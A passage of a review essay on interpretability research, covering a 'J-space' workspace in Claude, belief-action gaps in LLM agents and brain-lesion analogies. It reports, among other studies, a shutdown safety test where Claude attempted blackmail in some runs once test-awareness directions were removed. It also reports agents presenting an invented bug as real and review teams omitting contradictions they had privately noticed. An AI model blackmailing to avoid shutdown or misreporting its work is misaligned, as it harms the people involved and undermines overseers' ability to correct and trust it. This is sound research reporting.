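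This is a single dissociation, and differences in task difficulty could explain some of it. The spared tasks mostly involve choosing between options or copying part of a text, while most of the impaired ones require Claude to produce something new. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining "automatic" processing in language models as processing that does not depend on the J-space. On that definition, citing the spared tasks as evidence that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be circular. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

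A test modelled on the one GY failed provides a closer comparison. Claude read a sentence that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. When the direction for France was removed from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but was about five times as likely to name it when told to name a different country. Removing the direction from late layers made Claude less likely to name France under either instruction. The effect of changing a concept therefore depends on the layer as well as on whether the change is in the J-space.

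### Does location predict control?

The experiments show that changing the J-space part of a concept's representation usually has more effect than changing the rest, at least on reporting and two-step reasoning in Claude. They only suggest the more general rule that one set of representations controls flexible behaviour and another controls automatic behaviour. To establish that rule, researchers would also need to change Claude's representation of the language or line count outside the J-space and find that its continuation changes while its report does not.

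Viswanath describes something close to this in Llama-70B. When he injected concepts outside the J-space, the model denied any injection, although the injected activity still had causal effects. If that holds up, a representation outside the J-space can be useful for steering a model even if the model's self-reports don't reliably reflect it.

A state in the J-space may also fail to guide the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet Claude argued for the rejected option 88% of the time. This resembles an error signal that doesn't lead to a correction, though Claude may just have been continuing the text it was given.

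More direct evidence about control comes from a safety test in which Claude learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the invited commentaries, offers a simpler explanation. Removing the directions may have stopped Claude from writing those words in its reasoning, and the altered text could then have affected its decision. Nanda still expects some direct effect, because Claude also refrained from blackmail in the original runs where it never mentioned a test.

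Gurnee and colleagues also changed the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

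A natural next experiment on the triage model would be to split the direction that separates hazards from benign cases into its J-space part and the remainder, then steer with each at the same strength. If the J-space part worked much better, the J-lens would help developers choose what to change. If neither worked, the problem would have another cause.

### Results in other models

Nanda and two colleagues used an advance draft of the paper to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak effect on the model's reports, and the tests of holding concepts in mind were moderately successful. The tests with several languages and with typing errors also worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

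On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suggests some of the questions were too easy. If the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus one for "capital city", the model can add the two without first working out the country and then looking up its capital. Swapping France would then change the answer even though there was no second step. He finds Anthropic's evidence against this explanation convincing for Claude, but his own data do not rule it out for Qwen.

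*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing the direction for the concept in the question preserved 71% of the model's answers, while removing the direction for the answer preserved 19% and a control preserved 100%. Removing a larger set of J-lens directions preserved none of the answers, while its control preserved 88%. The lens clearly found directions that the model's answers depended on, but the evidence for a separate intermediate step was weaker.

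How the layers divide into bands also varies between models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared nine models that process images and text. The Qwen and DeepSeek models had a middle band somewhat like Claude's, but in the Gemma models the J-lens directions kept a similar arrangement through much more of the network.

### Is it a workspace?

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, separate three claims in their commentary. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms. They consider it a stronger claim still that Claude has the full workspace described by the theory, because that requires specialised modules that all receive the broadcast. They also warn that J-lens directions might influence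 many parts of the network just because the lens selects influential directions.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found a small group of attention heads that passes J-space activity from one token to others. Switching off this group, 1% of the heads in the workspace layers, cut reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce these reports. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive, but note that each head may carry only part of the J-space.

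Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the work a landmark. They also point out that the brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, which a standard language model lacks within a single pass through its layers. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, so Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude mixtures of two country names. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, they switched sharply toward one country. The part of the activations outside the J-space also switched, only a little less sharply, so the effect is not specific to the proposed workspace.

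In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the "global workspace" label, arguing that the paper drops most of the theory's requirements except those that naturally accompany reportability. He also notes that the simpler logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree about the logit lens, and agreement between two methods makes the structure more credible. Hoel's point about the definition is harder to answer, although a direction that lets a model say "spider" does not necessarily help it count a spider's legs. Nanda takes no strong position on the label and calls the structure a "cognitive space", a working memory for intermediate results.

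### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is having experiences. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something like access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel criticizes the J-space as an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. His objection applies to anyone who treats the J-space as a measure of experience, but the experiments on reasoning do not depend on that interpretation.

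The commentators disagree about how closely experience is connected to conscious information processing. Dehaene and Naccache think the apparent mystery of experience will disappear once scientists fully explain that processing. Butlin and colleagues consider the findings the strongest evidence for consciousness so far from studies of language models' internals. They remain highly uncertain whether Claude is conscious, because experience might also require a living body or some other feature that Claude lacks.

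Claude's descriptions of its experience do not settle whether it has experiences. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space, Claude's accounts of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, while changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. But the same thing happened when Claude described how a person felt on opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years.

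## Agents that state the right belief and choose the wrong action

Most of the evidence that language models fail to use what they know depends on a tool that reads their activations. A simpler approach is to ask a model what it expects to happen, then check whether its choice makes sense given the answer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this with three open models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, and also used probes to decode the models' beliefs.

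The models played games in which players have to guess something hidden. In the game with the clearest results, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of past moves, but not the fixed probability that the opponent plays A. The other games were a three-player form of poker and The Chameleon, in which one of four players does not know a secret word and tries to hide this.

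Sobotka and colleagues elicited stated beliefs by adding a question to the prompt, such as how likely the opponent was to play each move. To decode beliefs, they trained a linear probe to predict the true answer from the activations just before the model chose. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tests. But for the opponent's moves, a linear predictor given only the payoffs and the history did almost as well as the probe, because the answer is close to a simple count. The researchers use "belief" for the best estimate a probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it.

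### The best action given a belief

If the opponent plays A with probability q, then playing A earns on average

value of A = q × u(A, A) + (1 − q) × u(A, B)

where u(A, B) is the model's payoff when it plays A and the opponent plays B. The value of B follows in the same way, and the *best response* is whichever action has the higher value.

Best responses to the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. This figure makes the models look worse than they were. The researchers scored the probabilities a model gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action 95% would still earn slightly less than a rule that always chose it. A more useful measure is how much of the distance between random and perfect play a model covers, which for two actions is

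share covered = 2p − 1

where p is the average probability of the better action, with more weight on games where the choice matters more. Llama 3.1 70B covered 34.4%, so its p was about 0.67. The models also fell short of the best responses to the beliefs they stated themselves.

Many of these failures may have nothing to do with beliefs. In the researchers' sample prompt, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, so B is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are random, as they were here, half of all games have one action that is always better. A model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped. Sobotka and colleagues do not separate these games from the ones where the best action depends on the opponent's move.

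The letters labeling the actions also affected the choice. When A was the best response, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the order of the actions did not remove the preference for A. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced but did not consistently raise payoffs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, newer models that reason in writing before they answer, mostly lacked this kind of bias. GPT-5.4 mini, without such reasoning, would have gained from acting on its stated belief in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

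Steering the models along the probe's weights had a modest effect, moving their choices toward the intended ones in about 70% of trials of the A-or-B game, where chance was 50%. But a probe's weights are often a poor steering direction, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness, so this result is weak evidence of how strongly the models' choices depend on their beliefs.

In one version of the game, the models seemed to choose well without the relevant belief about their opponent. The opponent was one of two types, each with its own payoffs and resulting equilibrium strategy. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, although neither its stated answers nor the probe identified the type well. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama based its choices directly on the history and the payoffs.

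However, the score is hard to interpret. When an opponent mixes two moves in equilibrium, the other player's two actions have the same expected payoff. With the payoffs in the sample prompt, the first type of opponent plays A about half the time, and the model can expect about 6.4 points from either action. If the scoring program treated A as the correct choice in such ties, a preference for that letter could have produced the high score.

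### Walking into a reported wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a task with simpler facts in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model gpt-oss-20b moved one square at a time through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Before each of 3,194 moves, it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and picked a direction.

In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the square was blocked. Walking into a wall never helps, so these are the study's clearest conflicts between a stated belief and an action. But the answers came from separate runs, and the question may have made the model check for a wall when it otherwise would not have.

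The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it pick a move. In 161 cases, its preferred move had changed from an optimal one to a worse one. In 66 of these, its answers about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door all stayed correct. Finding the shortest route takes more than those six facts, so these 66 cases don't show that the model knew the best move and rejected it, and some may be planning errors.

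### Inferring what the agent values

A bad move might also mean that the agent wants something else. To allow for this, Okcu and colleagues used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from choices to the values that would explain them. They gave every state s of the maze a value g(s), calculated from the model's activations, and fitted the values so that moves to higher-valued states were more likely:

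P(move a in state s) ∝ exp(g(state reached by a))

They then combined these values with a probe's estimate of the current state. The *belief-action gap* is the average value of the best move under that estimate, minus the average value of the move the model made. The gap fell from 0.467 when the model answered immediately to 0.268 when it reasoned first, even though the probes' estimates of the model's position became less accurate.

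This measure is circular because it estimates the model's values from the model's own choices. If those estimates fit the choices poorly, many moves will look inconsistent with the model's values even when they are not. In new states, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of moves made with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap may have shrunk with reasoning partly because the estimated values fitted those moves better.

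In a related maze of four rooms, the same method predicted a planner's optimal moves 96.0% of the time and the model's own moves 45.4% of the time, so the activations distinguished good moves from bad ones well. But optimal moves follow directly from the state of the maze, while the researchers sampled the model's moves with some randomness, which makes them harder to predict.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

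Okcu and colleagues next combined the maze from one decision with the start of the model's reasoning from another. When they made the model choose immediately, it gave the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in that maze only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice also changed its preferred move in most cases, and did so 62.5% of the time even when the model had been at least 95% sure of its eventual move.

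Changing activations had much less effect. Steering toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as random steering. When the researchers replaced all the activations they targeted, at up to 12 tokens near the end of the reasoning, with those from another decision, the move changed as intended in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

The comparison is uneven because the added sentence named a move, while the researchers changed activations where a probe could predict how decided the model was, not which move it would choose. The model could also still read the rest of its reasoning, which favoured the original move. Neither the sentence nor the steering changed a specific belief about the maze, such as where a wall was, so the experiments do not show whether such a belief controls the move. The result with borrowed reasoning is more useful because it suggests that the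 model follows what it has already written more than the map in its prompt. If so, a correct answer to a new question about the map may reveal little about what guided the move.

### A clean report on a faulty contract

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui used a less artificial task. He had ten models review contracts and technical documents with contradictions planted between distant sections. In one contract, for example, a clause sent all disputes to arbitration while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Either one agent read the whole document, or five agents each reviewed some of the sections and their findings went into a single report.

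One of the models rarely found the contradictions even when working alone. The other nine missed 21% to 38% of them alone and 74% to 100% as teams. Most of the drop in detection is expected, because an agent that reviews only one of two conflicting clauses cannot see the conflict. The instructions also named sections that did not match the documents, but even with Fukui's corrected instructions, one model's detection rate still fell from 87.5% to 15.0%.

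The more puzzling cases come from private notes that Fukui collected from each agent. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, an agent noted that the contract looked "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", and listed the sections responsible. But the final report mentioned none of the four contradictions. The agents praised their work and worried whether they had been fair to an absent colleague.

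Fukui calls this *anosodiaphoria*, the neurological term for admitting a deficit without being concerned about it. He rejects "anosognosia" because the notes suggest that the agents had recognised the problem, and "sycophancy" because nobody in the task wanted to hear that the contract was sound. He uses the term only to describe the behaviour, and does not claim that the models have anything like brain damage, have emotions, or share a particular mechanism with patients. He also does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs. When he had a language model look for false reassurance in the reports, only 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged were real, depending on the prompt.

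Even as a description, the term "anosodiaphoria" may be too strong. A contract can favour one side in every clause without contradicting itself, so an agent could notice the bias and miss all four contradictions. The agents may also have noticed a problem but required stronger evidence before calling it a defect. Opus 4.7 teams reported only about a quarter of the planted contradictions, even with extended reasoning, and rarely raised false alarms. Finally, patients with anosodiaphoria are unconcerned about their own impairment, whereas the fault here was in someone else's document.

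### Patients who know the rule

Damage to the frontal lobes can produce a similar conflict in people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner (not David Milner of the two-streams theory) tested patients before and after surgeons removed part of the frontal lobe. Patients who lost tissue from the upper outer part completed an average of 3.3 rules before surgery and 1.4 after it, while a comparison group with removals elsewhere in the frontal or temporal lobes went from 5.3 to 4.9 (Kolb, 2022, *Brenda Milner*).

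Milner's 1963 study and Teuber's later work are well known for observing that some of these patients could state the right rule while they kept breaking it. We cannot tell from the scores how common this was, because a patient who never worked out the new rule would also keep using the old one. The test also does not isolate one cause of failure. Diamond (1991), in *Guidelines for the Study of Brain-Behavior Relationships During Development*, points out that people must both remember which rules have just failed and stop repeating a response that used to be right.

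Knowing the possible rules may not be enough either. Stuss had found that people with frontal lobotomies did poorly at card sorting even after hearing all three criteria. Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients*, therefore gave 46 people with brain damage the test under three conditions that varied in how specific the instructions were.

In 1996 John Duncan and colleagues gave the name *goal neglect* to cases in which people understand and remember an instruction but do not follow it. In their task, pairs of letters and digits flash quickly on a screen. People must read out only the letters on one side, ignore the digits and switch sides when a cue appears. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* reports that some people ignore the cue, although they can state the instruction before and after the task. This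 happens to patients with frontal damage and to some healthy people, especially those with lower *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Duncan's explanation is that people turn instructions into a *task model*, a working summary with limited capacity. As the instructions become more complex, some parts drop out or receive too little weight. The failure may reflect a general limit more than a broken link between rules and actions. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* cites studies in which frontal patients' card-sorting deficit disappeared once the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, although deficits in multitasking remained.

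Duncan's test is stricter than the model studies in one way, because the same person states the rule and breaks it in the same session. But a person who can recall an instruction before and after the task may still not have it in mind when the cue appears.

### Unused, outweighed or never the guide

All these cases allow at least three explanations. The system may not use the belief when it acts, a habit or another goal may outweigh the belief, or a different belief may guide the action. Healthy people often show the second. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who opens a browser to pay a bill and starts reading email instead. Llama's preference for the letter A looks like such a habit. Its choices became more balanced when the prompt included the belief, so it may also have failed to use the belief when the prompt left it out.

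Sobotka and colleagues could learn more from their existing games by separating out those in which one action is always better. If Llama does just as badly on those, its problem is mostly a preference for A or a failure to compare payoffs. In the remaining games, they could increase the difference between the payoffs. As the difference grows, Llama should more often choose the action its belief supports if a habit is competing with that belief, but not if it never uses the belief.

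To test whether the stated belief guides the action, researchers need to change the belief and observe both the report and the action in the same run. For example, Okcu and colleagues could insert a false sentence into the model's reasoning, such as "the square to the left is a wall", then ask about the square and request a move. If the model reports a wall but still moves left, something other than the reported belief guided its move. If the false sentence changes both the report and the move, the model can use a belief about walls once it is written in its reasoning, and the original collisions more likely happened because the model never checked for a wall.

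Fukui could give the private notes to the agent that writes the final report and ask it whether any two clauses conflict. If the agent identifies the contradictions, the team had the information and failed to use it. If it describes only a one-sided contract, the agents probably never found the contradictions.

A tester could ask a patient with frontal lobe damage to state the current rule just before each card. A patient who states it correctly and then breaks it has not forgotten it. The tester could then use cards that match none of the options under the old rule. If the patient now sorts correctly, the habit of following the old rule was probably overriding the current one.

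## Where the brain cases clarify interpretability claims and where they mislead

A patient who states the sorting rule and then breaks it has almost the opposite problem from GY, who chose correctly but often denied seeing anything. People can easily describe both as having knowledge they fail to use, and they describe language models the same way. The table compares ten cases. "Used" means the state affects what the person or model does next.

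| Case | Decodable | Used | Reported | Done | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, blindsight | His choices reveal it | Yes, in forced choice | Often denied | Correct choices | Forced choice, awareness reports, bets |
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | Validity, AUC 0.964 | Reaches output scores | No separate report | Always YES | Probe, logit margin |
| DF, blocks | Width, from her grip | Yes, in grasping | Cannot judge it | Fitting grip | Grip size, width estimates |
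| Gemma 2-2B, invented places | Invented or real, AUC 1.000 | At least partly | No separate report | Makes up about 70% of answers | Probes, steering |
| Healthy people, wrong key presses | Error, from scalp voltage | Unknown | Only some errors | Often corrected | EEG, corrections, error reports |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, triage | Hazard, AUC 0.982 | Not tested | No separate report | Flags 45% of hazards | Probe, phrase search, steering |
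| Anosognosia for paralysis | Paralysis, from behaviour | In some patients | Denied | Grip allows for it in 5 of 12 | Interviews, lifting tasks |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "pain" direction | Pain or sadness, at least 98% accuracy | Yes | Almost never | More harmful choices | Steering, probes, questions |
| Claude, language of a passage | "Spanish", in the J-space | Yes, to name the language | Correctly | Continues in fluent Spanish | J-lens, concept swaps |
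| gpt-oss-20b, maze | Position, key and door | Unclear | Wall reported correctly | Walks into it, in three cases | Probes, questions in separate runs |

### Which link breaks

GY and DF act on visual information that they do not acknowledge. The five patients with anosognosia who gripped objects toward the middle showed a similar pattern, as did Qwen2.5-7B under the "pain" direction. In all four cases, a state changes behaviour but the person or model does not report it.

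In the logic, invented-place and triage cases, by contrast, an observer with a probe can read a fact from the activations, but the model's output does not fit it. None of the three experiments included a request for a report separate from the answer, so they cannot show that a model acted on something it failed to acknowledge. The maze agent is the closest to the reverse of GY's case, because it described the wall correctly but walked into it.

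Sometimes a model's internal state is itself wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used probes to track whether a model represented a solution's reasoning as valid while evaluating it. When a faulty argument ended in a correct answer, the representation tended to drift toward "valid" as the evaluation went on. Forcing the model's verdict to match its late activations would then make the two agree without correcting the mistake.

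Calling all of these cases "hidden knowledge" makes it harder to see which repair each one needs. If a model resembled GY, its developer would want to improve its reports and leave its choices alone. The triage model needs better choices, and the drifting model needs a more stable internal state.

### What the brain cases clarify

DF could use a block's width to guide her grasp but could not judge the width, so there may be no single answer to whether someone "knows" it. A claim that a model knows something should likewise name the task in which the model can supposedly use that knowledge.

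*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three checks that researchers at Anthropic applied to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to many descriptions and pictures of the bridge, its strongest responses were only to the bridge, and amplifying it changed what the model wrote. Only the third check concerns control, and the control it showed was crude. The amplified model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

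How researchers ask a question also affects what a model reports. In *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026), a version of Qwen3 trained to name its own numerical precision was right in 99.9% of forced-choice trials. It named the right format in only 86% of free answers, mostly because it sometimes gave no format, and it almost never named a wrong one. The information was present in both tests, and the scores differed because of when the model had learned to report it.

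Blindsight research also shows that a bias can easily look like a dissociation. A strict criterion, meaning that a Yes answer requires strong evidence, explains some of GY's results, and many language models have one too. When Dong and colleagues asked whether a tool would be useful, 9 of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well answered Yes less than half the time, even with the strongest evidence. Someone who looked only at each model's most common answer would conclude that these nine could not tell useful tools from useless ones.

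The same problem affects much more capable models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer cases and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap between reasoning and decision because it committed to some action more readily, often the wrong one. The gap can therefore shrink without a model getting better at turning knowledge into decisions.

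Neuroscientists have also had to learn how to interpret a classifier that reads brain activity. Sadeghi and Becker borrow a distinction from a 2014 paper on neuroimaging by Haufe and colleagues. A classifier's weights w are a *filter*, which may give a large weight to a signal only because that signal helps to cancel noise. To find the *pattern*, the direction in which the activity changes along with the classifier's score, one multiplies the weights by the covariance of the activity:

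pattern ∝ Σ_h w

In the earlier example of a truth signal plus noise beside the noise alone, the best detector had w = (1, −1). If the truth signal has variance s² and the noise has variance n², and the two are independent, then

Σ_h w = (s² + n² − n², n² − n²) = (s², 0)

The pattern points only along the truth signal, as it should. It also explains why steering along the mean difference often works better than steering along the best probe's direction. But the pattern describes where the information varies and cannot show that the model uses it.

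A related lesson from the error-related negativity (ERN) is that a signal that accompanies errors may not be a warning about them. Okcu and colleagues sorted the maze agent's activations into clusters and found that the same ones became more common whenever its preferred move changed, whether for better or worse. A probe trained only on changes for the worse might look like an error detector, but it would mainly detect changes in the preferred move.

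### Where the comparison misleads

A stroke can trap information in one part of the brain by destroying the cells that carried it elsewhere. This is a poor analogy for a standard language model, where every layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it. If a probe can find a fact at some token, the later layers at that token receive the activations that contain it. If the model still fails to act on the fact, the cause is usually what those layers have learned to do with it.

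Models have routes of a kind in their attention heads, which carry information between tokens, so a fact may be present at one token and absent at another. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models rely on "parallel mechanisms", which they consider a fundamental difference from human understanding. If several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, removing one may change little.

Removing part of a model may even help. When Galeone and colleagues switched off attention in the last nine layers of Gemma 2-2B, the model refused 75% of questions about invented entities, up from 60%, while its correct answers about real ones fell from 100% to 95%. The samples were small, so the improvement may be chance. Even so, a surgeon would not expect a patient to do so well after losing a comparable share of the brain.

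Patients have lost an ability they once had. DF saw shapes normally until she was 34, so her case shows what a developed visual system can still do after particular damage. Many models, however, never had the ability in question, including the uncompressed models that Izawa and colleagues asked about their own precision. Before training, the models in *Do You Feel Dizzy?* identified their own precision correctly 11.5% of the time, no better than chance. After training, they were almost always correct, even in six languages and after long documents. A failure that training removes so readily is poor evidence that detecting and reporting are separate faculties. It may only mean that earlier training didn't reward connecting the two.

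Models are much easier to test than patients. There is only one GY and one DF. Both patients changed over the decades researchers studied them, and GY read the resulting papers. Researchers can save a model's exact state mid-task, ask one copy for a report and another for an action, and repeat the test as often as they like.

A 1997 experiment by Bridgeman and colleagues came about as close to this as one can with people. According to Henke, participants saw a target inside a frame for one second. When the frame is off-centre, the target seems to shift the other way. Participants learned only after the display vanished whether to judge the target's position by pressing a key or to point at it. The frame affected their judgments much more than their pointing. Because they did not know the task while looking, they could not have paid attention differently for the two tasks. Tests of reporting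 and acting seldom meet this standard in language models, although it would be easier to meet with them than with people.

A drawback of copies is that even ten thousand runs of one model are evidence about only that model. Copies of Gemma are identical, unlike two patients with similar damage, who have different brains and histories.

The brain cases mislead most when they are applied to consciousness in models. Researchers take GY's denials seriously because people can usually tell whether they see something, but nobody has established that a model's answers about its own state deserve similar trust. In one test by Singh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B had to report either a hidden change to its activations or no change. It reported a hidden change on 10.9% of the trials that had one, but on 48.5% of those where the prompt merely told it that it was obsessed with a concept, so its reports followed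 the text more than the activations.

Calling a model's failure "blindsight" or "anosognosia" suggests that an experience is missing, or that the model once had insight and lost it. Studying control doesn't require either assumption, because a developer can ask whether an internal state changes the model's answer without deciding whether the model has experiences.

### What a dissociation can establish

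Differences in task difficulty can imitate a single dissociation, particularly in language models, where the "report" is often a free answer and the "knowledge" is a choice between two labels by a trained probe. The double dissociation was supposed to solve the problem of difficulty, and it does rule out the simplest alternative. Suppose that two abilities depend on one quantity s, such as the amount of healthy tissue:

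A = f(s) and B = g(s)

If scores on A and B both rise with a single general ability, s, a patient who does better than another on A cannot do worse on B. DF and RV, the patient with optic ataxia, each did better than the other on one of the two, so they cannot differ only in how much of s they have left.

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988), John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out that a double dissociation is still possible with one process if one score rises with s while the other falls. The criterion is an example. Take two people who both have a d′ of 2, one with a criterion two standard deviations above the midpoint and one with a criterion two below it:

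| Criterion | Signals noticed | Blanks correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16% | 99.9% |
| Lax | 99.9% | 16% |

The two people have the same sensitivity and differ only in how readily they report a signal. Someone who treated noticing signals and rejecting blanks as separate abilities would seem to have found a strong double dissociation.

Dunn and Kirsner recommended looking for a *reversed association* instead. This requires at least three conditions, in which the two scores rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. A single quantity s cannot produce both results if each score only rises or only falls as s increases, because the scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions. Such evidence is hard to collect from a few patients. With a model, researchers could weaken a component or continue training in small steps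 and plot one ability against the other at dozens of points.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a broader worry in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed each of about 3,500 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start. About 45% of the removals had no effect and about 45% stopped all three games, but some stopped only one.

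The chip has no Donkey Kong module, even if one transistor is needed only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders. Its transistors carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, which the games use differently. By the usual reasoning, the two transistors would show that the games depend on separate processes, which is true only in a trivial sense. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A probe could presumably have read the brightness from them, although they had no direct role in setting it.

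This is a serious warning for anyone who removes components from a language model and names them after the task that fails, but it doesn't show that dissociations are worthless. The games were a poor choice of behaviour because no part of the chip exists to run a particular game. Tests that separated adding numbers from storing them would probably have revealed much more. Researchers rarely know the right division in advance, so dissociations are more useful for testing a theory than for coming up with one.

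Henke argues that the theory of two visual streams is simpler than a separate correction for each illusion and movement, and that it also predicts which illusions should affect movement most. Illusions that arise in the primary visual cortex (V1), before the streams divide, should affect both judgment and movement, while those that arise later in the ventral stream should have little effect on movement. Henke reports that the limited evidence so far fits this prediction. Anatomical evidence and magnetic stimulation of healthy people also support the theory. A double dissociation is most convincing when one theory predicts it along with several other results, and a rival theory needs a separate explanation for each.

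### Six tests for a claim of control

The brain cases and the microprocessor suggest how to test the claim that finding a state in a model gives control over its behaviour. The tests that take less work come first, and if the claim fails one of them, the later tests can become unnecessary.

1. Compare like with like. The probe and the model's answers should face the same cases on the same scale, and steered and unsteered replies should come from the same way of generating text.
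2. Try to predict the same fact without activations, from the output scores or the visible text.
3. Look for confounds, such as vocabulary, length or the source of the examples, that could produce the probe's success.
4. Push along the direction that the probe detected, and along random directions with the same strength.
5. Measure what else the push changes, including answers that were already correct.
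6. Repeat the tests on new material, new wordings and, if the claim is general, other models.

The second test can change the conclusion. Sadeghi and Becker compared their probe with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The probe was better at identifying questions the model could answer correctly, but it was no better than entropy at separating uncertain errors from confident ones in any of the three models. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the maze agent was from its activations, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but reasoning length alone gave 0.64.

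In the games studied by Sobotka and colleagues, a linear predictor given only the information in the prompt stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium. The probe did better, so the model must have done part of the computation.

A probe can score well and still be influenced by a confound. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared ordinary probes with versions from which the researchers had erased an irrelevant feature. On restaurant reviews where the feature and the concept had been closely correlated in training, the two versions' scores for decoding the concept differed by less than 0.01. But in one model, erasing the feature reduced its measured influence on the probe from 0.83 to 0.34, a change that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

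Steering experiments need random directions as a comparison because some answers change when the model is steered in almost any direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered models on questions that the models had answered wrongly but could sometimes answer correctly when sampled again. Their chosen directions corrected 11% of these answers in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the comparison, the 11% in Llama might have looked like a modest success at retrieving facts the model had failed to produce.

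New material is often the hardest test for a probe. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes to detect when a source that a model was reading contained an impossible confidence interval (a statistical range that cannot be right). Within one subject area, the AUC reached 0.995. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, when the researchers moved the probes to other subjects and had the models combine several sources. The change of task may explain part of the drop, but probes for flawed methodology still worked after the same two changes. Using a more flexible, nonlinear probe did not restore performance on the impossible intervals.

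The steering strength that works also varies between models. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2-2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model, and the larger Gemma 2-9B was resistant to the intervention. A developer who moves to a new model will probably have to search again for a strength that works, and may not find one.

A direction that fails the early tests could still pass the last three. It would then be useful for controlling the model, but we couldn't attribute its success to the probe having found the state it was meant to detect.

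### The tests applied to medical triage

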